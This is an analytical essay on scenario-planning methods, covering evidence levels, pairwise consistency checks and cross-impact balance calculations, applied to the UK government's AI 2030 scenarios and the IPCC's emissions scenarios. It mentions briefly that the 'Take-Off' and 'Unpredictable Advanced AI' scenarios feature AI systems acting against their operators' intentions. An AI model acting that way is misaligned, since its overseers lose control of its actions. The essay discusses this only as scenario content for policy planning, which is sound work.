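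People discussing what is plausible may still be thinking about what is likely. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) asked participants for extreme values that were still probable or still plausible, and the answers were similar. Derbyshire finds this unsurprising, since people's idea of the plausible comes from the past. The result fits the doubts that Selin and Rafael Ramírez raise in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* about keeping the two ideas apart, though they call their own findings tentative. It is also unclear what agreement about plausibility measures, since people may agree partly because a story is well told. Schmidt-Scheele notes that researchers know little about how users judge the plausibility of a set, and draws on narrative theory, linguistics and psychology to find out what influences them.

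In practice the two approaches overlap. The 2024 Hamburg assessment had 73 authors, who had to agree on what their evidence meant. They warn that they may give too much weight to northern European views, and they brought in co-authors from Brazil, Nepal, Vietnam and elsewhere to reduce the risk. Their method differs in that an outsider can look up the finding on each driver and dispute it.

### Does evidence favour the familiar?

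On the six-level scale of Wiek and colleagues, a trend that simply continues reaches level 6, while a change that has never happened anywhere cannot get past level 1. They don't recommend using the levels to pick the "best" scenarios, which would produce a set of extended trends with no surprises. They want planners to keep some poorly supported states in a set, because these may be the most interesting ones.

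But if a scenario only has to meet the minimum to stay in the set, the test rejects very little. Physicists have published theoretical work on warp drive, Voros's example of a merely possible future, and a lenient assessor could count this as theoretical insight. A high threshold, however, would exclude new developments. The test is therefore better for recording how strong the evidence is for each part of a scenario than for deciding what belongs in the set.

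Precedents also become less useful the more a scenario differs from the present. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann uses the term "plausibility squared" for having to judge what is plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. For example, a planner who borrows the Dutch cycling culture for Phoenix in 2050 has to ask whether people would cycle in a city several degrees hotter. The planner has to compare the Netherlands with that future Phoenix, which only the scenario describes.

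The Hamburg method can handle new things better, because a driver may push toward an unprecedented future. Its weak point is its theory of change. Some researchers expect decarbonisation to follow an S-curve, in which a technology spreads slowly, passes a critical point and then quickly replaces its rival. Suppose a clean technology has 3 per cent of its market and doubles its share every three years. After six years it has only 12 per cent, but after twelve it has 48 per cent. An assessor who looked only at the early years would judge the driver far too weak. Engels and colleagues reject this model because social change often comes in waves and people can often tell only afterwards whether a change was permanent. Both are good reasons to be cautious about announcing a tipping point, but they don't rule one out. The Hamburg list also has no separate driver for technology, so a sudden fall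 in battery prices would affect the verdict only through drivers such as corporate responses and consumption.

The verdict of "not plausible" can also change with policy, because it describes the policies and habits of a particular year. In 2023 the team still counted fossil-fuel divestment among the drivers that supported decarbonisation. A year later they found that pressure on investors was easing and investment in new fossil-fuel projects was soaring, so they counted it among those working against decarbonisation. The method also allows changes in the opposite direction.

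### Could AI systems do most AI research by 2030?

The six levels can also be tried on a claim that many AI scenarios depend on, that AI systems will automate most AI research by 2030. Wiek and colleagues wanted more trials on cases without a location, and this is one. "Elsewhere" has to mean another field of work. The claim breaks down into at least four parts:

| Part of the claim | Best precedent | Level |
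|---|---|---|
| AI systems write research code and run experiments | they already do this in AI companies | 6 |
| Companies let them act without approving each step | financial firms let software trade on its own | 3 |
| Machines take over most of a research job | electronic computers replaced people who did scientific calculations by hand | 2 |
| AI systems choose the questions and judge the results | prototypes | 1, or unranked |

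If the prototypes count as level 1, every part reaches the minimum and the parts do not contradict one another, so the claim is plausible. It is not highly plausible, because only one of the four parts reaches level 6. But an assessor could split the first row into writing code, fixing it, running experiments and plotting the results. Four of the seven parts, a majority, would then be at level 6, and the claim would count as highly plausible even though nothing about AI had changed.

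The levels also don't depend on the date. The claim would get the same score if it said 2060, although people disagree most about the year. The Hamburg method is better suited to judging the date. An assessor could list drivers such as the supply of computing power, companies' willingness to hand over decisions, and regulation, and then ask whether each is moving fast enough for 2030. A driver might support automation without supporting most of it by that year, just as climate litigation supports decarbonisation but not net zero by 2050.

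## Removing combinations that cannot coexist: the UK government's AI scenarios

A scenario can have evidence for each of its parts and still combine parts that cannot occur together. A planner can check for this before writing any stories by comparing the factors two at a time to find which of their states rule each other out. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this approach for its first set of AI scenarios, published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

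The office worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews. They began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: capability, access (who owns AI systems and who can get hold of them), safety, use and global cooperation. To keep the number of combinations manageable, the office gave each factor only two extreme states, which it called an "unrealistically binary simplification". Pairwise testing cut the 32 combinations to 13, and an expert vote helped pick the final five.

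### The grid and the pairwise check

The technique used to remove these combinations is general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017) dates its beginnings to the 1930s, while *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) dates them to the late 1940s. People have since used it for purposes ranging from engineering design to creative writing.

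The planner lists the states of each factor in a column of a grid, sometimes called a Zwicky box, and compares each state with every state in the other columns. If two states cannot coexist, the planner removes every combination that contains both. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that this saves work because each new factor multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly.

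| Grid | Factors and states | Pairs to check | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI scenarios, 2023 | 5 factors, 2 states each | 40 | 32 |
| Swedish rescue services' readiness for chemical accidents | 4 factors with 4 states, 1 with 3 | 144 | 768 |
| UK AI scenarios, 2026 | 6 factors, 5 states each | 375 | 15,625 |
| A larger grid | 7 factors, 6 states each | 756 | 279,936 |

Checking pairs in the 2023 grid takes more judgements than reading all 32 combinations would, but the planner has to give a reason for each pair, which others can dispute. Pairs can also be rated on a scale. For *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how humanity's future technology might look from far away, researchers rated every pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They had an AI model, Claude, supply arguments but made the decisions themselves.

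### Contradictions, conflicts and objections

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair. One is that the two states contradict each other by definition. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, a policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter.

More often the conflict is empirical, meaning that the pair is impossible or very unlikely given what we know about the world. A Japanese study of disaster planning checked types of hazard against ways of reducing risk. It ruled out preventing earthquakes, which nobody can do, but kept the option of reducing their consequences through building codes. Ritchey says that earthquakes cannot be prevented "yet". An empirical conflict can disappear when technology changes, so a planner who reuses an old grid should check these pairs again.

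A normative objection concerns what people should do. A planner might strike out widespread use of unsafe AI because no responsible government would allow it, but that would remove a future that governments need to prepare for. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, accepts normative constraints but wants planners to use them carefully and label them clearly. These constraints make more sense in a grid of policies to choose from than in a grid of futures that may happen whether or not anyone wants them.

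The UK office left out futures that were "largely benign or favourable" for reasons unrelated to consistency. It wanted officials to practise on difficult problems, and most of its experts thought good outcomes would require government action. The office stated these reasons and added that better futures were not implausible, so readers know that their absence from the set is not evidence against them. Readers know much less about the futures that the pairwise check removed.

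### One elimination by hand

Open access is hard to combine with low global cooperation. The office's definition of open access includes many small developers, models that people run on their own machines, and an "unconstrained supply of inputs", including chips. Its definition of low cooperation includes countries withholding resources from one another, more conflict and more disruption to supply chains. If countries withhold chips and conflict disrupts deliveries, the supply of chips is not unconstrained. The pair is removed because, read strictly, the two definitions come close to contradicting each other.

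Ruling out open access with low cooperation removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations and leaves 24, because the other three factors (capability, safety and use) can each take either state.

The office evidently kept this pair, because two of its five final scenarios contain it. In one of them, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, but open-source developers still overtake the big companies by combining several smaller systems that need less computing power. This story makes sense, and it conflicts only with the clause about unconstrained inputs, one of several things the office had included in its definition of open access.

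The pair should therefore stay, and the definition should change. Comparing states with one another exposes those that are vague or overloaded, which Ritchey calls "garbage detection" and considers one of the main benefits of the check. In 2026 the office moved constraints on inputs from the access factor to capability. Its stated reason was that constraints are more directly related to capability, but the change also removed most of the contradiction.

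### From 32 combinations to 13

Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations in this grid. Each further pair usually removes fewer, because some of its combinations have already gone, but ruling out four pairs can be enough to get from 32 combinations to 13. The shortlist may therefore depend on only a few judgements. GO-Science published the pairs that its experts found most coherent, with a sentence of explanation for each, but not the pairs it ruled out or the 13 combinations that remained. By Kosow's standard of traceability, an outsider can see what the office considered but not why it dropped any particular future.

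The published pairs also show that a consistency check can easily turn into a judgement about likelihood. The experts matched low safety with low capability, because many weak systems would be hard to regulate. They also matched it with high capability, because regulation tends to lag behind fast progress. Both reasons are sensible, but matching low safety with both levels of capability mostly shows that the experts expect low safety. The office said it eliminated combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which combines a test of likelihood with a test of consistency.

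Planners can also count the same reason twice. Ritchey warns that if two factors are related only through a third, adding a constraint between them can remove possible futures. The UK experts matched high cooperation with high use partly because cooperation would prevent large-scale misuse and so build public trust. That reason depends mainly on safety. A planner who had already compared safety with use, and then ruled out low cooperation with high use for the same reason, would lose every future in which AI is safe and widely used but governments are hostile to one another. The office avoided this mistake by including *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, which has high use, fairly high safety and low cooperation.

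The opposite problem occurs when every pair is possible but the whole combination is not. Open access can coexist with high capability, for example after a leak, and with safety if the models are too weak to do much harm. High capability can coexist with safety if a company keeps its system locked down. Having all three at once is much harder, because anyone who can download a powerful model can also remove its safeguards. A pairwise check lets this combination through unless the planner rules out open access with safety, which would also remove the harmless futures with weak models. The planner has to keep the pair and delete the few implausible combinations separately.

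None of the five published scenarios has both open access and good safety, although the office noted that open models allow more people to look for faults. On the office's scale of 1 to 5, the two scenarios with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three with controlled access score 4 or 5. An official who compares the scenarios therefore cannot tell whether a policy fails because models are open or because they are unsafe.

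### What the vote added

A pairwise check does not determine which of the remaining combinations to publish. *Polyscene* (2026) groups morphological analysis with other methods that count a combination as a scenario if it is consistent, and by that standard all 13 were equally good. The office asked experts to vote, looking for five that were diverse and interesting.

Experts can add information that the grid lacks. They may know that one combination would make ministers reconsider a policy while another would only repeat what everyone already expects. They can also see differences that the factors leave out. Of two futures with the same states, one might be a sudden crisis and the other a slow decline, and officials would need different plans for each.

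Judging diversity is harder because it is a property of the whole set. Thirteen scenarios can form 1,287 sets of five, too many to compare by eye. Voting for scenarios one at a time can produce a set that lacks variety even when every voter wants it. Suppose ten people each choose two scenarios from a list that has two scenarios about an AI race and three about calmer futures. Every voter picks one of each kind. The race scenarios get five votes each, while the calm ones get four, three and three. Both race scenarios win, although nobody voted for that pair.

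The office doesn't state in either of its reports how many people voted, what the results were, or whether they voted for single scenarios or whole sets, so it is unclear whether this happened. The outcome does look somewhat one-sided. No scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation, and in 2026 the office merged two of the five because they overlapped. But the filter or the decision to exclude benign futures may already have removed most of the cooperative scenarios, leaving voters little choice.

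It would have been better to have a computer find, say, the ten sets whose scenarios differed most, and then ask the experts to choose among them. The experts could still have rejected a set that was varied but useless. They would also have seen what each set lacked, which is difficult when looking at one scenario at a time.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published its update, which added labour displacement as a sixth factor and scored each factor on a five-point scale. The scores below come from the two reports. Each 2026 scenario is listed after the 2023 scenarios it developed from, and the one with no predecessor is last. The update also changed some labels, including "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption".

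| Scenario | Set | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 2023 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2023 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 2023 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Transformation Economy | 2026 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
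| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2023 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Take-Off | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In the new scenario, *Augmented Growth*, AI brings an economic boom, most workers keep their jobs, and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which partly reverses the earlier decision to leave out favourable futures. It is the only scenario in either set with high cooperation.

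*Take-Off* combines *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* with parts of *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. The office merged them because both were about AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, but one had open access and the other had tightly controlled access. The merged scenario scores 2 for access, so the set no longer has a future in which anyone can download the most capable AI. *Take-Off* does fill a different gap by combining controlled access with very poor safety, which no scenario did in 2023. It also resembles superintelligence, which the office kept out of its main set in 2023 and treated as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030 and offered only as a shock for testing plans.

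An annex to the new report, Annex C, explains the main changes for each scenario:

- *AI Disappoints* became *Slow Burn*. Use fell from 2 to 1, the lowest level the office considers plausible for 2030, and access rose because open models would probably remain available.
- *AI "Wild West"* became *Open Frontier*. Capability fell from 3 to 1, so the scenario now describes a slowdown.
- *AI Disrupts the Workforce* became *Transformation Economy*. Use rose from 3 to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before large numbers of people lost their jobs.
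- *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* became *Take-Off*. Safety fell from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1.

The change to *Transformation Economy* corrects an inconsistency that the earlier process had let through, since moderate use fits poorly with mass automation. The annex mistakenly gives the new access score for *Slow Burn* as 2, while the scenario has 3. It also leaves out some smaller changes, such as the fall in capability from 4 to 3 in *Transformation Economy*. The old and new numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the office rewrote the scales. A capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

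The office says it used the same methodology as before, but it describes the elimination and the vote only for 2023. For 2026, it reports that it reviewed the factors, updated the scales, rewrote the scenarios and tested them with experts in workshops and peer review. It mentions no new shortlist or vote. It seems to have revised the old set, with one replacement and one merger, without searching the new scenario space.

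This was probably quicker, and it let departments that already used the scenarios keep working with familiar themes. But there is no particular reason to expect the five combinations left from a grid of 32 to represent a grid of 15,625. Repeating the full check would have taken 375 judgements, or about 12 hours at two minutes each. Checking only the two extremes of each factor would have taken 60 judgements. The office had already done part of this work, since another annex lists how the new factors relate to one another.

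### Strong AI that few people use

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its 2026 scenarios generally assume that higher capability will bring higher adoption, because better and more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. In line with this assumption, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The set has no scenario in the 36 per cent of the grid where capability is 3 or above and adoption is 3 or below.

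The share of the grid these combinations take up doesn't measure their probability, and many of them may be unlikely. But the office says such a future could come about if companies restrict access to their best systems, or if laws, regulations, habits and the way organisations work keep people from using them. It adds that fewer workers might then lose their jobs, even though AI could do the work.

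The 2023 set included one scenario of this type, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. Capability was at 5, but use was only at 2, partly because cyberattacks and accidents had made the public nervous. The merger removed this scenario. The experts' 2023 list of coherent pairs did not link capability and use. The 2026 list links them in both directions, although the office notes exceptions.

The gap matters for budgets. Suppose the Treasury expects powerful AI to raise productivity and tax revenue. It can learn from *Transformation Economy* that profits may go abroad and unemployment may rise. But no scenario includes powerful AI that British firms hardly use because insurers won't cover its mistakes and the best systems stay inside the companies that built them. The country would then get little of the growth and could still face attacks from people who had stolen or copied those systems. *Slow Burn*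 has low adoption, but its AI is also weak and its security is good, so it describes a much easier situation.

The set also lacks a scenario in which AI is weak but almost everyone uses it. *Open Frontier* comes closest, with capability at 1 and adoption at 3. Even a capability score of 1 means a large improvement on 2026, so firms could spend the rest of the decade putting such systems into every office and hospital without any further breakthrough. Neither this combination nor strong AI with low use is contradictory. A new pairwise check would probably have kept both, and the people choosing the set would then have seen them.

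## Calculating internal consistency: the climate panel's emissions scenarios

A pairwise check tests whether two states can occur together, and most can. For example, strong safety effort is compatible with rivalry between the major powers, but it may not last if rivalry keeps pushing companies to skimp on safety. Cross-impact balance analysis calculates whether the parts of a scenario support or undermine one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed it in 2001 and published a full description in 2006.

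Since the 1960s, experts had been scoring how one development affects another and using the scores to calculate which futures were probable. Critics objected that expert opinions could not support such complicated mathematics. Weimer-Jehle's method needs only addition and comparison, and it produces no probabilities.

### How the method works

The planner chooses factors and states, as for any grid. Experts then score how much each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They score only direct effects, because the calculation accounts for the indirect ones.

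To test a scenario, the planner adds up the scores that each state receives from the other parts of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if each factor's chosen state has a sum at least as high as that of any other state of the same factor. If a factor fails this test, its shortfall is the gap between its highest sum and the sum of its chosen state. The scenario's inconsistency is the largest shortfall.

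Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the condition as

Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l)

for every factor j and every state l of that factor. Here z<sub>i</sub> is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) is the score for the effect of state k of factor i on state l of factor j.

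The table below has invented scores for the three AI factors from the first section.

| State | Effect on progress (slow, fast) | Effect on safety (weak, strong) | Effect on relations (rivalry, agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | – | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Fast progress | – | −1, +1 | +2, −2 |
| Weak safety effort | −1, +1 | – | 0, 0 |
| Strong safety effort | +1, −1 | – | 0, 0 |
| Rivalry | −2, +2 | +2, −2 | – |
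| Agreement | +1, −1 | −2, +2 | – |

In this example, rivalry speeds up AI progress and weakens safety effort because everyone is afraid of losing. Fast progress makes governments more suspicious of each other, but it also alarms people enough to raise safety effort a little. Strong safety effort slows progress slightly because testing takes time.

The two scores in each cell add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever promotes one state tends to hold back its opposite. Only the difference between the scores affects the result, however, so replacing (−1, +1) with (0, +2) would change nothing.

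Combination 5 has fast progress, weak safety effort and rivalry. Its sums are:

- **Progress:** weak safety gives (−1, +1) and rivalry gives (−2, +2), so slow gets −3 and fast gets +3. Fast passes.
- **Safety:** fast progress gives (−1, +1) and rivalry gives (+2, −2), so weak gets +1 and strong gets −1. Weak passes.
- **Relations:** fast progress gives (+2, −2) and safety has no effect. Rivalry passes.

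The same sums for all eight combinations give these results:

| Combination | Progress (slow, fast) | Safety (weak, strong) | Relations (rivalry, agreement) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: slow, weak, rivalry | −3, +3 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | 6 |
| 2: slow, weak, agreement | 0, 0 | −2, +2 | −1, +1 | 4 |
| 3: slow, strong, rivalry | −1, +1 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | 4 |
| 4: slow, strong, agreement | +2, −2 | −2, +2 | −1, +1 | **0** |
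| 5: fast, weak, rivalry | −3, +3 | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | **0** |
| 6: fast, weak, agreement | 0, 0 | −3, +3 | +2, −2 | 6 |
| 7: fast, strong, rivalry | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | 2 |
| 8: fast, strong, agreement | +2, −2 | −3, +3 | +2, −2 | 4 |

Only combinations 4 and 5 remain, and both are self-reinforcing. In combination 5, rivalry speeds up AI progress, which intensifies the rivalry. In combination 4, agreement supports safety work, both slow AI progress, and slower progress gives governments less to fear from each other.

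A pairwise check would have kept all eight, because no two of these states contradict each other. Combination 6, which the first section described as free of contradiction, ties for the worst score. Combination 8, which many readers would like best, also fails, because safety work and the agreement both slow progress, while fast progress strains the agreement.

Someone who wants combination 8 can treat these failures as a list of obstacles. They would need safety work that does not delay new systems and an agreement strong enough to withstand fast progress. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) suggests using the method this way. Participants first describe the futures they want without worrying about consistency, then use the calculation to help identify the obstacles.

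The method can also reveal links that nobody entered. Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances, each of whom agrees with a statement, disagrees or is indifferent. That makes 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations, and only two are consistent. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both combinations. Neither influences the other, but both listen to Helen, so checking Tom and Ray only as a pair would not reveal the link.

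### One score changes the answer

The experts in the worked example thought fast progress would raise safety effort only a little, so they scored the effect (−1, +1). Suppose they had expected a much stronger reaction, perhaps because a powerful system would frighten its developers, and had scored it (−3, +3).

In combination 5, weak safety now gets −3 from fast progress and +2 from rivalry, for a total of −1. Strong safety gets +3 and −2, for a total of +1. Combination 5 fails because it has weak safety, the lower-scoring option. The totals are the same in combination 7, which passes because it has strong safety. With the score halfway between its old and new values, weak and strong safety tie, and both combinations are consistent.

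| Effect of fast progress on safety (weak, strong) | Consistent combinations |
|---|---|
| −1, +1 | 4 and 5 |
| −2, +2 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| −3, +3 | 4 and 7 |

A minister who receives the first result would prepare for an AI race with weak safeguards, while the third result would lead them to prepare for one with strong safeguards, which is a very different problem. Yet the experts behind these two results disagree about only one score, and informed people could easily disagree about it. Anyone who publishes such an analysis should therefore change the scores one at a time and report which scenarios remain consistent.

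### Forty scenarios from four storylines

The best-known test of existing scenarios with this method concerns greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, for which six modelling teams had turned four storylines into 40 numerical scenarios. The IPCC's later assessments relied on these scenarios to project climate change.

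The IPCC's A1 storyline has very rapid economic growth, a world population that peaks in mid-century, and new, more efficient technology. It splits into a group that relies heavily on fossil fuels (A1FI), one that moves to other energy sources (A1T), and one that balances the two (A1B). A2 is a much more divided world in which regions rely on themselves. B1 and B2 give more weight to the environment, B1 through global solutions and B2 through local ones.

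The IPCC also used the storylines to keep the numbers consistent. The IPCC's *A Roadmap to the SRES Scenarios* explains that rapid technological change would fit poorly with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes, so modellers should not combine them. The writing team likewise judged that one population projection suited two of the four storylines.

These judgements are sensible, but a person can keep only so many in mind. Ten factors have 90 possible effects on one another, counting each direction separately, and a writer who gets each one roughly right may still produce a storyline whose parts work against each other.

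Vanessa Schweizer tested the storylines for her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. She also helped write the evidence test that Wiek and colleagues tried on Phoenix. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), she and Elmar Kriegler scored the four main storylines for internal consistency. They also used the method to assemble and rank a very large number of other combinations of the same kinds of assumptions.

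The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The IPCC had presented its scenarios as equally plausible, but Schweizer concludes in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* that they were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends. Some described self-reinforcing developments, while others described unstable conditions that would probably turn into something else.

The low-emission A1T scenarios became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy does more to promote clean and efficient energy. Their consistency therefore depends heavily on how strongly one thinks policy affects energy, much as the result of the worked example depends on how people react to fast AI progress.

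Schweizer and Kriegler also found that the published set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's report. In the ranking, these futures were perfectly consistent, and they stayed consistent when Schweizer changed the scores.

Readers of the official summary saw even less variety at this end of the range. The full report distinguished a version of A1 based on coal from one based on oil and gas, but the two were merged into one group during the summary's approval. An official who read only the summary would not have known that the modellers had worked out a separate scenario in which the world makes synthetic fuel from coal on a large scale.

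Schweizer blames gaps like this on overconfidence. People imagine futures that resemble the trends of their own time and give too little thought to the extremes. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite two other comparisons in which the calculation found futures that a group discussion had missed. They also describe a study of steel production in which combining every state with every other would have overstated the range of futures.

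Some researchers now want to run this check before any modelling starts. In *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, Song, Zhang and Lu warn that energy models can produce scenarios whose numbers are consistent but whose social and political assumptions contradict each other. The IPCC's teams would have benefited from it in the 1990s, since correcting a storyline takes much less work before six teams have modelled it.

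### Futures that do not last

Schweizer's "transition" scenarios are grounds for an objection to the whole method. A scenario in which a country is halfway through replacing its coal plants may well fail the consistency test, because old industries and new laws push in opposite directions. Such a country could still exist, and governments need plans for it, since much of what planners care about happens while a society is changing.

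Weimer-Jehle's method does offer a way to look at change, called succession. The planner starts with any combination, switches every failing factor to the state with the highest sum, and repeats this until nothing changes. Starting from combination 8 in the worked example, with fast progress, strong safety and agreement, the steps are:

1. Progress becomes slow and relations turn to rivalry (combination 3).
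2. All three factors switch, giving fast progress, weak safety and agreement (combination 6).
3. Safety becomes strong and rivalry returns (combination 7).
4. Safety becomes weak, which gives the consistent race of combination 5.

But if the planner switches only the first failing factor each time, progress slows and the process stops at combination 4. The same starting point leads to a race under one rule and to slow, careful cooperation under the other. In reality, the outcome might depend on whether AI companies slow down before governments fall out.

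The number of combinations that lead to each result should not be read as a probability, because it can depend on the rule for switching factors. When every failing factor switches at once, six of the eight combinations end at the race and two at cooperation. When one factor switches at a time, four end at each. Weimer-Jehle notes that the choice of rule can change these counts but never affects which scenarios are consistent.

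The objection is more serious for scenarios that cover a shorter period. The IPCC's scenarios run to 2100, and a combination under constant pressure is unlikely to last for decades. For a set of AI scenarios about 2030, there is much less reason to expect everything to have settled. Combination 7, a race with strong safeguards, has an inconsistency of only 2. A government could spend years in that situation, still able to protect the safeguards, before competition wore them down. A planner who kept only the two consistent combinations would leave this period out.

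One solution is to keep scenarios that are only slightly inconsistent. The researchers who prepared the successors to the IPCC's set ranked about 1.5 million combinations of 13 factors and worked with the 1,000 most consistent. A cut-off like this can include some futures that are still changing, but the planner has to choose it. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) proposes another solution, which is to divide the future into periods and link them. The planner can then describe a path that passes through combination 7 without assuming that the world stays there.

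### Whose judgement is in the scores?

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the scores are experts' judgments. Eric Kemp-Benedict, who otherwise praises Schweizer and Kriegler's study, warns that the experts' worldviews shape the results and that the formal procedure hides this. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote another group of researchers who complain that the method processes opinions with "an air of rigour".

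Agreement within a panel doesn't solve the problem, because an apparent consensus may just be a majority vote or the opinion of the most senior person in the room. Suppose seven of ten experts in the worked example think fast progress raises safety effort a little, and three think the increase is large. If the majority decides, combination 7, the three dissenters' future, drops out. It would be better to run the calculation once for each group and publish both results, as one German study of climate adaptation did with its participants' conflicting worldviews.

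Like a pairwise check, the scores cannot represent any effect that depends on three factors at once. In the worked example, strong safety effort always slows progress by the same amount. But it might slow progress under an international agreement, because everyone has to wait for the same tests, and speed it up under rivalry, if customers trust only the company with the best safety record. The planner has to write a special rule to represent such a difference.

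Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, defend the method against the charge that it merely presents opinion as analysis. Climate projections depend on assumptions about society, which researchers have usually chosen very subjectively. Lloyd and Schweizer distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that cross-impact balance analysis is more objective than the traditional approach. After discussing whether all seven meanings are appropriate for scenarios, they conclude that climate research needs them because the climate exists independently of what anyone thinks about it.

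Their argument is convincing as far as the procedure goes. Anyone with the table of scores above can recalculate all eight combinations and get the same result, whereas two groups who discuss the same question for a day may arrive at different futures. But two panels could fill in the table differently and get different results, even though each could reproduce its own.

The greater advantage is that critics can see where they disagree. Someone who thinks the worked example underestimates how people would react to fast AI progress can change one cell and find out whether it matters. A critic of a group discussion would have to guess what the participants had assumed. This works only if the planners publish the scores and their reasons for them in a form that outsiders can follow. Kosow found that planners in the German and Peruvian projects mostly had not done so.

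Lloyd and Schweizer admit that the work also takes a lot of time. Most analyses have 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. A panel scoring 15 factors with three states each has to give nine scores to each of 210 pairs, counting each direction. At 30 seconds a score, the 1,890 scores would take almost 16 hours. Panels therefore leave out factors that matter less, and these omissions can affect the result as much as a wrong score.

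### Consistent and wrong

A scenario can pass the test and still describe something that will never happen, because the test only checks it against the experts' beliefs. If one of those beliefs is false, the result will be based on that error.

A few years of fast emissions growth are weak evidence about a whole century. When Schweizer finished her doctorate in 2010, several recent studies had found global emissions tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, which seemed to support including the carbon-intensive futures she had found missing.

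Later research cast doubt on much of this end of the range. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) examines why so many scenarios project a shift back to coal. It attributes this to estimates of future production based on all the coal in the ground, and to an untested assumption that producers will keep learning to extract more of it. Correcting for this bias makes futures with vast coal use "exceptionally unlikely". These include RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway that many climate studies used.

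A future with plentiful coal can easily be internally consistent, because plentiful coal keeps energy cheap, cheap energy supports growth, and growth increases demand for coal. But if the experts all accept the same overestimate of how much coal people can mine, every score based on it is biased in the same direction. Changing the scores slightly tests whether the result survives small disagreements, so it will not expose this shared error. To find it, someone has to check the estimate against mines and geological surveys.

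Schweizer and Kriegler still showed that the IPCC's set underrepresented a type of future that was at least as internally consistent as those it included. Whether the IPCC should have included more of these futures was a separate question, which depended on how much coal the world could really use and how much damage such a future would do. An engineer designing a sea wall might want to consider extreme emissions even if they were unlikely, while someone forecasting coal prices would not.

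Inconsistent scenarios can also come true. The experts may have left out a factor that makes an unlikely combination possible, or scored its effects wrongly. In the worked example, an inspection system that both powers trusted could keep an agreement in place during fast AI progress. The table has no factor for inspection, so combination 8 fails regardless of how well inspection would work.

### Language models as the panel

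Because the scoring takes so long, researchers have begun to give it to language models. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts specialised in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Ross and Ross told the model to make the experts argue and not to let them agree too quickly, but the panel had to reach one answer on every point.

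The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, which gives 3<sup>15</sup>, or about 14.3 million, combinations. They filled in the whole matrix and gave every score a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They also added a rule that pairwise scores cannot express. Fast permitting helps the electricity grid grow, and the rule strengthens this effect when the public supports the energy transition.

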